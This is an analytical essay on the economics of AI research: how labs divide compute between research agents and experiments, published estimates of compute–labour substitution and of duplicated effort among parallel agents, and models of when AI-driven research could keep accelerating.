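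Epoch AI expects that in a compute shortage, large models will become more expensive and everyday users will move to smaller ones. Anthropic has already reduced quotas at busy times and rewarded customers for using its models at other hours. For an outside organisation that needs the best models for research, a shortage could raise *c* even while the cost of matching last year's performance keeps falling. A lab with its own chips wouldn't pay the higher price, but each agent would use capacity that the lab could have sold for more.

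### What stops the growth

Spending that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year. At that rate, the median OpenAI researcher's spending would rise from $2,400 a day to almost $10 million a day by October 2027. Even at the slower rate of 62% a month, it would grow more than 300-fold, to nearly $800,000 a day.

Chip production grows much more slowly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. With AI investment already approaching $1 trillion a year, Epoch AI argues that speeding up chip production much further would require dramatic changes in the economy.

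A leading lab's compute can grow faster than the chip supply for a while if the lab takes a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Taking all of it would multiply their compute by three to five, a gain that monthly doubling would use up in about two months. They would also have to pay for it, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is already growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

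Most employers will probably reach a spending limit before they run out of chips. Apple's reported allowance of $300 a day is an eighth of what the median OpenAI researcher uses. People also have to find useful work for the agents and review their results. Stewart calls it an open question whether there will be demand for so many agents.

A lab can briefly put off these limits by moving chips to agents from other uses. Suppose agents take 6% of a lab's compute, the lab's capacity for running them grows 4.6-fold a year, and the compute they use doubles every month. Agents would occupy all the lab's chips in about five months, or in about eight months if their use grew by 62% a month. That would leave no chips for experiments or customers, so the lab would have to slow the growth well before then.

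## Dividing compute between agents and their experiments

A lab needs research chips both for agents, which design experiments and interpret the results, and for running the experiments. The best division depends above all on how well extra labour can make up for fewer experiments, and published estimates of this vary widely.

### Deriving the best split

Suppose a lab has a fixed amount of compute, *C*, for research. It uses a share *s* to run agents and the rest for experiments. Each unit of compute spent on agents yields *k* units of labour, so the lab has *ksC* of agent labour and (1 − *s*)*C* of experiment compute. Economists often combine two such inputs in a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

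**output = [a × (ksC)^ρ + (1 − a) × ((1 − s)C)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

The weight of labour, *a*, is between 0 and 1. The compute–labour elasticity, σ, measures how easily labour can replace experiment compute. When σ is near zero, adding more of one doesn't help without more of the other. For example, ten times as many ideas bring no extra progress if the lab can test only as many as before. When σ is above 1, the two replace each other so easily that a lab could make some progress with only one of them.

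At the best split, the lab gains nothing by moving another chip from one use to the other:

1. A little more compute for agents raises output in proportion to a × k^ρ × s^(ρ − 1).
2. A little more compute for experiments raises it in proportion to (1 − a) × (1 − s)^(ρ − 1).
3. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives the ratio of agents' compute to experiments' compute:

**s/(1 − s) = (a/(1 − a))^σ × k^(σ − 1)**

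If agents do all the work, the best split does not depend on total compute, *C*. A large lab and a small one should then divide their compute in the same proportions, but this changes when human researchers do some of the work.

When agents need less compute to run, *k* rises, and the lab can get the same labour from fewer chips. The lab should then reduce the agents' share of compute if σ is below 1, moving some of the freed chips to experiments, increase it if σ is above 1, and leave it unchanged if σ equals 1.

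Suppose labour and experiments have equal weight and *k* starts at 1, so agents get half the compute whatever σ is. Then agents become four times as cheap:

- **σ = 0.5:** the ratio is 4^(−0.5) = 0.5, so the agents' share falls to a third. The lab still gets 2.7 times as much labour as before.
- **σ = 1:** the ratio is 4^0 = 1, so agents keep half the compute and do four times as much work.
- **σ = 2:** the ratio is 4^1 = 4, so the agents' share rises to 80%. The lab gets 6.4 times as much labour and cuts its experiments by 60%.

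If agents become 100 times as cheap, the three cases have little in common:

| σ | Agents' share of compute | Research output compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 3.3 times |
| 1 | 50% | 10 times |
| 2 | 99% | 50 times |

With σ at 0.5, output can never exceed four times its starting level, even if agents cost nothing, because the lab has only so much compute for experiments. A poor split of compute also reduces output more when σ is low. At the start of this example, a lab that gave agents a quarter of its compute instead of half would lose 25% of its output if σ were 0.5, but only 7% if σ were 2.

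Better models, better serving software and new chips all raise *k*. By Li's figures, new chips meant that the same rated compute could serve about 1.8 times as many agents in mid-2026 as a year earlier. If each unit of rated compute was no more useful for experiments than before, the ratio of agents' compute to experiments' compute should have fallen by a quarter with σ at 0.5, or risen by 80% with σ at 2.

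If experiments need more compute, the effect on the split is the same as if agents needed less. If every useful experiment takes ten times as much compute, the formula still holds with 10*k* in place of *k*. This matters because labs keep training larger models, and nobody is sure how much larger experiments must become as a result.

### What labs' past spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the main attempt to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They wanted to know whether AI systems could keep speeding up their own improvement on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, experiments cap research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. They consider that condition fairly implausible.

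They looked at how four labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek) responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a lab buys more of it per researcher, and the size of the response reveals σ:

**ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)**

Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If labs respond by doubling their compute per employee, σ is 1 and they divide their spending between compute and staff as before. If they quadruple it, σ is 2 and their spending on compute doubles relative to their spending on staff. If they keep compute per employee the same, σ is zero.

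The data came from several places:

- **Staff:** headcounts from PitchBook, a business database, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees.
- **Wages:** financial statements for DeepMind (2014 to 2023) and OpenAI (2016 to 2018), and job postings, salary websites and news reports for the rest.
- **Price of compute:** rental rates for the chips each lab was probably using.
- **Training compute:** Epoch AI's estimates for each lab's notable models, added up by year.
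- **Research compute:** one third of training compute for every lab in every year, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

The data consist of 27 observations, each for one lab in one year. The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 2.58, which means that the two replace each other very easily.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which experiments have to grow along with a lab's largest models. Here the research input is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can afford:

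**near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute**

The factor *x* reflects how well small experiments predict large ones. If a lab can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth the size of its largest, *x* is 1,000. In this version the estimate of σ is −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labour and experiments seem to be almost useless without each other.

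Over the decade, labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. One of the two versions compares the price of compute with wages. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, so labs that spent a larger share on it were substituting it for labour. The other version compares wages with the cost of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest models grew so quickly. In that case, labs presumably spent a larger share on experiments because they couldn't do without them.

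The conflicting values of σ imply opposite changes in how a lab should divide its chips. Suppose agents get 20% of research compute and then come to need only a tenth as much compute to do the same work. Their share should rise to about 90% if σ is 2.58, but fall to about 2% if σ is zero.

### How far to trust the estimates

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with changes to the data or method:

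| Change | σ, using raw compute | σ, using near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| None (main estimate) | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Relative wages predicted from local pay for skilled workers | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, while the other estimates in its column are above 1. A value of 0.89 would make labour and compute weak complements, and agents' share would fall slightly as they got cheaper. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, which is too large to rule out a value below 1. The case for strong substitution therefore depends mostly on the early years and on one way of pricing compute.

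The near-frontier estimates rest on weaker data, although they look steadier. Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute is a third of training compute for every lab and year, so every lab in their data runs the same number of near-frontier experiments each year. They therefore can't observe a lab running more or fewer, which is what they need to measure. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed much over time.

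Adding training compute to the equation changes σ greatly, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right measure. This supports the near-frontier version, but less strongly than it seems to, because research compute in these data is just training compute divided by three. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the equation and was bound to explain most of the variation.

Whitfill and Wu also note that their data cover only four companies, that they treat all labour as equal in quality, and that a lab's own choices may affect the wages it pays. The data end before agents did much research. Applying the estimates to agents means assuming that agent labour combines with experiments in the same way as human labour.

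Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model that assumes algorithmic progress follows from investment in compute, which rules out runaway progress from software alone, but it doesn't provide a new measurement of σ. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive and offer no replacement.

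### Do agents use up the compute their ideas need?

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* criticises forecasts in which a lab trains a digital researcher on a large cluster and then runs millions of copies on the same chips. If the copies occupy the cluster, the lab can't use it to train the next model. The article guesses that a lab might use about 60% of its compute to serve customers, 30% to train its next model and 10% for experiments. Compute for agents has to be taken from one of these uses, and taking it from experiments reduces the input that the article considers the real limit on research.

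If a lab moves 6% of its total compute from experiments to agents, a 10% share for experiments falls to 4%. If experiments are the only limit on progress, the agents have to make the remaining experiments 2.5 times as productive for the lab to break even.

But the guess of 10% is probably far too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments, meaning all training that didn't directly produce the weights of a public model. Epoch AI has found similar proportions at Chinese companies. If the magazine is right that training and experiments take 40% of a lab's compute, Epoch AI's ratio would give experiments 36% and final runs 4%. Moving 6% from experiments to agents would leave 30% for experiments, and the break-even improvement would be only 1.2 times.

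Epoch AI's ratio is also a problem for Whitfill and Wu. It implies that experiments use nine times as much compute as final training, while Whitfill and Wu assumed a third as much. The news report they relied on may have separated experiments from final training differently. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ, since it would only change the constant in their equation. But if experiments grew relative to final runs over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

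The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that labour can save compute. Whitfill and Wu mention better experimental design, better selection of ideas and preliminary tests at small scale. Two hypothetical examples give an idea of the possible savings:

- **Choosing better:** One idea in ten works, and a lab tests all of them. If agents can weed out half of the bad ideas in advance without losing any good ones, the lab needs 5.5 tests per success instead of ten.
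- **Running better:** A fifth of training runs contain a fault that ruins them, and nobody notices until the end. If agents catch 79% of these faults, which is OpenAI's success rate for monitoring runs, and stop each faulty run after a tenth of its planned length, the lab saves about 14% of its compute.

Together these would roughly double the number of successes per chip, well above the break-even of 1.2 but short of 2.5.

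Real agents may not be so useful. In METR's NanoGPT tests, GPT-5.5 spent many of its experiments on small adjustments to the same settings. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's research staff still think they pick promising directions better than AI does, though one doubted the advantage would last long.

Some evidence suggests that it won't. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of the choices that Claude and human researchers made in AI research. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. A lab whose agents choose better than its staff could get more from each experiment, even if the agents never ran any.

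Smaller experiments could save far more compute than either of the examples above. If agents found a way to learn from runs a ten-thousandth the size of the largest model instead of a thousandth, *x* would rise tenfold and the lab could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate of σ assumes that *x* stays fixed. If extra labour can raise *x*, labour replaces compute more easily than that estimate suggests.

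How far this can go depends on whether small models respond to changes in the same way as large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gundlach and others, which found that better algorithms made initial training about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale but 2.5 times at the scale of leading models. At those rates, training becomes 3.4 times as efficient over three years for small models and nearly 16 times for large ones. A lab that tested only at small scale would have underestimated many of those improvements and might have rejected some.

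The need for large experiments also varies across research topics. An agent trying to make a model run faster can check each change on a few chips in minutes, but testing a new model architecture may require a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources. A lab should therefore probably give agents a larger share of compute for work on model speed than for architecture research.

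METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence from inside a lab. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing employees. They found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers that number very uncertain.

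If experiments had already been a strict limit at Anthropic, extra AI labour could have sped up progress only by making each experiment more productive. METR's finding is therefore evidence against the most pessimistic interpretation of a near-zero σ, in which agents contribute almost nothing without more experiment compute. But the finding concerns growth in training compute, and Anthropic may have increased its experiment compute faster than its training compute. METR's index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement.

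METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would stop progress over the next twelve months. However, Infobae reports that METR isn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted evidence includes the analysis of bottlenecks.

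### How labs divide their research compute

No lab has published how much of its compute goes to research agents and how much to experiments. The available figures measure different things:

| | Agents | Experiments | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research compute in 2024 (Epoch AI's estimate) | not listed | 90% | 10% final training |
| A typical lab's total compute (Inference Magazine's guess) | not listed | 10% | 30% training, 60% customers |
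| A leading lab's total compute in late 2027 (Dean's forecast) | 6% | 35% | 59% |
| Spending in METR's NanoGPT runs | 10% to 30% | 70% to 90% | none |

In Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, agents get about 15% of the compute assigned to agents and experiments together. We can't infer σ from a single split like this. Agents might get 15% because labour has a low weight in research, or because σ is below 1 and agents now need very little compute. We can distinguish these explanations only by seeing how the split responds when *k* changes. If running an agent took a quarter of the compute it takes in Dean's scenario, and agents and experiments together still had 41% of the company's compute, agents' share of the company total should fall from 6% to about 3% with σ at 0.5, stay at 6% with σ at 1, or rise to about 17% with σ at 2.

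METR's runs give the only measured split in the table that includes agents, and it looks similar to Dean's. But those runs count tokens at list price, and if 80% of that price is profit, agents accounted for only 2% to 8% of the cost of supplying the compute. The agents also chose their own experiments, often wastefully, so the runs don't show the best split.

Cunningham and colleagues explain why the missing figures would be useful. They treat experiment compute, inference compute for agents and human researchers as separate inputs. If a lab spends its money well, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort would rise with 1% more of that input. For example, a lab that spends 5% of its research budget on running agents must expect 1% more agents to add about 0.05% to its research effort. The lab could be wrong, but it has far better information than outsiders.

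The share also affects the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation, the loop could sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise in a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index increased research effort by at least 15%. One of their methods estimates this effect as:

**effect of one point = γ × agents' share of research spending**

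The factor γ measures the value of better models relative to more copies, and older estimates put it between 0.15 and 0.3. With those values, the effect reaches 15% only if running agents accounts for at least half of all research spending, including salaries.

Their other method starts from Anthropic employees' reports that Claude made them four times as productive. Models had improved by 16 points, so this comes to a gain of about 9% per point. For the first formula to give 9%, agents would have to account for 30% to 60% of research spending, but Cunningham and colleagues think the agents' share is still low. They consider the fourfold figure an overestimate, which would explain at least part of the gap. The estimates of γ may also be out of date, since they come from 2023, before coding agents.

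The best evidence of how labs' spending is changing comes from OpenAI, which said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold over the previous six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less.

The rising share doesn't prove that σ is above 1, because the formula describes a lab that has finished adjusting, and OpenAI clearly hadn't. If *k* rose as fast as the cost of a fixed benchmark score has been falling, it grew about 3.6-fold in those six months. For that to explain a hundredfold shift, σ would have to be at least 4.6, far above even Whitfill and Wu's highest estimate. More likely, agents became able to do jobs they couldn't do before, and OpenAI was catching up with a large number of worthwhile uses.

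### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways to measure σ directly. A lab could give teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. That would be expensive, though using agents as the labour would make it cheaper. A lab could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

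It would be hard to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute, by asking managers what would happen if labour doubled. With equal weights on the two inputs, doubling labour while holding experiment compute fixed raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, a difference few managers could detect. A hundredfold increase in labour would double output if σ is 0.5 and multiply it by 30 if σ is 2. Labs couldn't test an increase that large with human staff, but they may be able to with agents.

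In the survey mentioned earlier, OpenAI asked researchers a similar question, about what they would trade to keep their agents for three months. The median answer among the 101 respondents was 30% of the team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

Together the two answers give a rough idea of how much compute matters compared with labour. Suppose agents multiply each person's effective labour by *m*, and a team would do equally well with all its people and no agents or with 60% of its people and agents. Then 0.6 × *m* = 1, so *m* is about 1.67. If the team would also do equally well with agents and 70% of its compute, and σ is 1, then:

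**1.67^(1 − b) × 0.7^b = 1**

Here *b* is the weight of compute in the team's output, and the equation gives about 0.59. With σ at 0.5 it gives 0.48, and with σ at 2 it gives 0.64. OpenAI's researchers therefore seem to regard compute as about as important as labour, or somewhat more so. Their answers fit any of these values of σ, so we can't use them to tell how well labour replaces compute.

The 30% figure measures what all the agents together are worth to a team. It isn't the share of compute they should get, because the best split depends on the value of the last few agents added. The first agents may fix bugs that would have held up everyone for days, while the hundredth may tidy code that nobody reads. If the agents use much less than 30% of the team's compute, then by this measure they are worth much more than the compute they use, but that doesn't mean the team should run more of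 them.

The trade was also hypothetical and covered only three months. A team could postpone its largest experiments for that long with little harm, but losing its agents would disrupt its work right away. Over several years, the same researchers might be less willing to give up compute.

### OpenAI's reassigned chips

OpenAI's response to the August 2026 restrictions on its Astra model is also evidence about how scarce experiment compute is. In the following week, OpenAI cut the number of chips used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by 59.2% and raised the number used for reinforcement learning on other models by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the cut.

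Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in question, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI's researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, as one would expect if experiment compute is scarce. But nobody replaced experiments with agent labour, or agent labour with experiments, so the episode provides no estimate of σ.

It also doesn't measure the value of the new work. OpenAI had presumably been using the chips for Astra because it thought that was their best use. If the replacement experiments were half as valuable per chip, the restriction reduced the value of this research by about 9%, even though 98% of the chips were still busy.

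## Why twice the agents give less than twice the research

A lab that doubles its agents usually gets less than twice the progress, even when it has plenty of chips for experiments. Some agents repeat what others have already tried, and some of the work still falls to people, whose numbers haven't changed.

### Duplicated effort

Economists call the repetition "stepping on toes" and express it with an exponent, the duplication parameter λ:

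**rate of progress ∝ (research effort)^λ**

| λ | Twice the agents | 100 times the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no duplication) | 2 times the rate | 100 times the rate |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 6 |

Nobody has a good estimate of λ, and modellers have used values from about 0.4 to 1. Progress also slows because ideas get harder to find, and historical data mix the two effects. The usual model is:

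**growth rate of technology = constant × effort^λ × technology^(−β)**

Here β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When technology grows steadily, its growth rate equals λ/β times the growth rate of effort, so the data determine only that ratio. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an estimate of 3.1 for β for the whole economy between 1930 and 2015, assuming λ is 1. A β of 1.55 and a λ of 0.5 would fit the same growth rates equally well.

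Estimates for software have the same problem. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) measured the ratio in five fields, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) added language models.

| Field | Overall returns to research (λ/β) |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 |
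| Solvers for logic problems | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Language models | 1.07 to 3.21 |

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also uses the ratio, because it determines whether progress speeds up or slows down over the long run. But a lab deciding how many agents to run next month needs only λ, since ideas hardly get harder to find in a month. Cunningham and colleagues propose dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort, which again gives only the combined effect. Isolating λ requires putting different numbers of researchers on the same problem at the same time, which is hard to do with people but fairly easy with agents.

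### Many agents on one problem

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave up to 100 copies of a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, from speeding up chip code to writing formal proofs. A program scored every attempt and kept the best. When the agents worked alone, 20 of them achieved 60% to 94% of the gain that about 100 achieved, depending on the task. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of a large number of attempts, *N*, is roughly:

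**expected best score ≈ average + spread × √(2 ln N)**

Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raises the last term by only 41%.

These results probably overstate how much duplication would hurt a lab, because all the agents worked on the same problem and only the best answer counted. A hundred agents fixing a hundred unrelated bugs would hardly repeat each other's work. The amount of duplication depends on how many separate problems the lab has that are worth solving.

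When Wang and colleagues put agents in teams of ten with a shared forum, the best of ten teams scored 27% higher on average than the best of 100 lone agents. The gap was widest on a hard mathematical proof, where the best team scored 54.8 points and the best lone agent 19.0. But on the four tasks where they also tried a single team of 100, ten teams of ten scored 8% to 30% higher. Agents copy each other quickly. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads good ideas but also draws a large team towards a single approach. The evidence on large teams is thin, with one to five runs for each size.

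*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2026) held the total number of tokens fixed and varied how many agents shared them. One task was to make a program finish in fewer clock cycles. A single agent took 98 hours to use a billion tokens, and 15 agents took 15 hours. The final programs were almost equally good, at 1,109 and 1,107 cycles. The 15 agents had therefore wasted hardly any tokens by the end, although they were well behind the single agent after a quarter of the budget.

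Fifteen workers were only 6.6 times as fast as one, which gives a λ of about 0.7 if we count workers. If we count tokens, λ is close to 1. Some of the loss that looks like duplicated work when we count workers may be time spent waiting. On four longer programming tasks, the best number of workers varied but was never 15, though most of these results come from single runs.

Zhang and colleagues avoided much of the repetition by having one agent, the Advisor, give each worker a different experiment. Without these assignments, workers repeatedly built the same feature, and progress over the next 100 million tokens fell by 10% to 84%. The Advisor used at most about 0.5% of the tokens. Wang and colleagues got worse results with a manager than without one, because workers had to wait for it. In Zhang and colleagues' system, ordinary software keeps the records and summarises them for the Advisor,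 which may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues also used a much stronger model.

### Are copies worse than colleagues?

People disagree about whether copies of one model would duplicate more work than human researchers do. Human researchers have had different educations, while copies of a model share the same training and therefore many of the same habits and blind spots. The copies are therefore likely to miss the same ideas.

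Some measurements support this worry. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored high but varied little from run to run, so extra runs added little. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that newer models generally gain less from several independent attempts. Better models may make more similar mistakes from one attempt to the next, or they may find the right answer the first time, in which case the lab can use the other copies elsewhere.

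But a lab that hires more people eventually has to take less talented ones, while the thousandth copy of a model is as good as the first. A value of λ estimated from human research would include that decline in talent, so it could be too low for copies. Copies can also share one record of past experiments and take orders from one coordinator. On long lists of well-defined jobs, they will probably duplicate less work than people would, but their similarity matters more when the job is to think of something new.

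### The ceiling set by human work

Duplication slows the growth in output from extra agents but never stops it. Work that agents can't do sets an actual limit. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a large number of tasks, of which AI can do a share α. The lab has human labour *L* and "effective compute" *X*, the work that its agents supply, in researcher-equivalents. People can do any task, but when agents are plentiful they do best to concentrate on the tasks that agents can't do. Research capacity is then:

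**R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))**

In this formula σ is the task elasticity, or how easily more output on some tasks makes up for less on others. (It is not the compute–labour elasticity, which has the same symbol.) Tadepalli assumes σ is below 1, which makes the exponent on *X* negative. As the number of agents grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, and research capacity approaches a ceiling:

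**L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))**

Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. The table shows research capacity at that value, compared with having only the human staff.

| AI labour per human researcher | Half the tasks automated | 90% of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 researcher-equivalents | 4.3 times | 11 times |
| 100 | 5.5 times | 68 times |
| 1,000 | 5.8 times | 207 times |
| Unlimited | 5.9 times | 367 times |

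With half the tasks automated, a tenfold increase in agents, from 10 researcher-equivalents per person to 100, raises capacity by just over a quarter. If λ is 0.5, research speeds up by only 13%. With 90% of tasks automated, the same increase multiplies capacity by six and the rate of progress by 2.5.

At that point the lab gains far more by automating another task than by adding agents. The simplest case is σ = 0, where no task can make up for another and the ceiling is 1/(1−α). Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Automating half the tasks lets people concentrate on the other half and doubles output. Going from 50% to 60% raises the ceiling from 2 to 2.5, but going from 80% to 90% raises it from 5 to 10. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) points out that a company therefore gives up more by holding back on automation the more it has already automated, especially if it fears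 that a rival will gain a permanent lead.

The size of α is hard to estimate. Anthropic has sorted its research and development into 378 categories and rated how far it has automated each, but it has published only totals, which Tadepalli couldn't use. The number of completed tasks is a poor substitute, because a single human decision can delay a thousand finished tasks.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared people and AI models at choosing experiments, a task that once seemed safe from automation, on eight research problems. The people and models only proposed experiments, and the same coding agent ran them all, with at most 40 hours on one H100. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's result with 2.3 times less computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

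These problems came with a clear score, and nobody had to decide which problems were worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a new invention, but neither did the human experts' submissions, so the test may not have left much room for one. The tasks left to people are probably becoming fewer, but they include some of the hardest to measure.

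### When progress could keep accelerating

Tadepalli's main question is whether AI research could speed itself up indefinitely on a fixed stock of chips with a fixed human staff. In the model this requires two things:

- **Efficiency:** each doubling of cumulative research must at least double the work that a chip's agents can do on automated tasks.
- **Capability:** each doubling of cumulative research must at least double the ceiling set by human work.

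Efficiency includes better performance at tasks AI can already do, while capability means being able to do new tasks. If only efficiency improves fast enough, agents become abundant, but the research still has to wait for people to do the tasks agents can't. If only capability improves fast enough, agents can do more kinds of task, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so each task gets less labour.

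Tadepalli uses recent growth rates in logarithmic units (0.69 a year means doubling each year). The efficiency of AI on fixed tasks has grown by about 0.92 a year, and research staff at leading labs by 0.86. The ratio of the two is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, which means each doubling of research has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time:

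1. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software.
2. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work.
3. With σ at 0.61, each doubling of research raises the ceiling about 11-fold. That is 3.45 doublings, far above the one that the condition requires.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the literature. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of runaway progress, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover noisy estimates. The more dependable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations.

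### How much the model leaves out

The most serious omission is experiment compute, as Tadepalli acknowledges. The model covers only how AI labour replaces human labour, so a lab could meet both conditions and still stall for lack of chips to test its ideas. Experiments have also been a growing input to research. Counting them would raise the past growth of research inputs from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year and lower the efficiency ratio to 0.8, below the threshold.

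A difference between people and copies could have the same effect. The ratio of 1.07 comes from a period when labs grew by hiring people. If λ is 10% lower for agents than for those people, and nothing else changes, the ratio falls to 0.96.

The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together. Using Epoch AI's figure, a 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, would raise the ratio to about 3, but that fall also includes cheaper chips and lower profit margins.

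No one has measured the task elasticity. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from an economic model of automation, which relied on studies of how machines replace labour in the wider economy, and tries values from 0 to 0.83. With 90% of tasks automated, those values give ceilings from 10 to more than 700,000 times human capacity, so the 367 in the table is only an illustration.

Even the high capability estimate could be wrong, because it depends on how much research consists of long tasks, and only 15 of the tasks with measured times took people more than four hours. If σ is 0 and Tadepalli's lowest estimate for the task lengths is right, the ratio drops from 3.45 to just over 0.5. The model also assumes that people will always do some of the tasks, so it doesn't apply to a lab that has automated everything.

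### More agents or more thought

A lab can use the same number of tokens for many short attempts at a problem or a few long ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) works out when to stop and start afresh by comparing long agent sessions with independent attempts, whose value is easy to calculate. If eleven independent attempts are equally likely to be the best, the best of ten beats the eleventh with probability 10/11. That is a gain of 400 points in Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players, for ten times the tokens.

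Four coding agents, each given up to 100 million tokens per task, often beat this rate early in a session, as they learned from their own results. Later they all fell below it. On a shape-packing puzzle, the agent Kimi Code fell below the rate at 38 million tokens, so Liu and colleagues predicted that three sessions would be the best use of 100 million. Three sessions did beat one long session by 264 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 82% of the time, and they beat ten short sessions by 355 points. The point where an agent falls below the rate varies by task, and for now a lab has to measure it.

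Liu and colleagues suspect that an agent commits early to one approach and then only refines it. By contrast, the best human programmers in the same kind of contest kept improving for days, and in one contest the top ten eventually overtook the agents.

Wang and colleagues saw an even earlier slowdown in their small model. On a machine-learning task, giving one agent 12 hours instead of six raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for six hours, also 12 agent-hours in total, scored 5.4 points more than one agent did in six.

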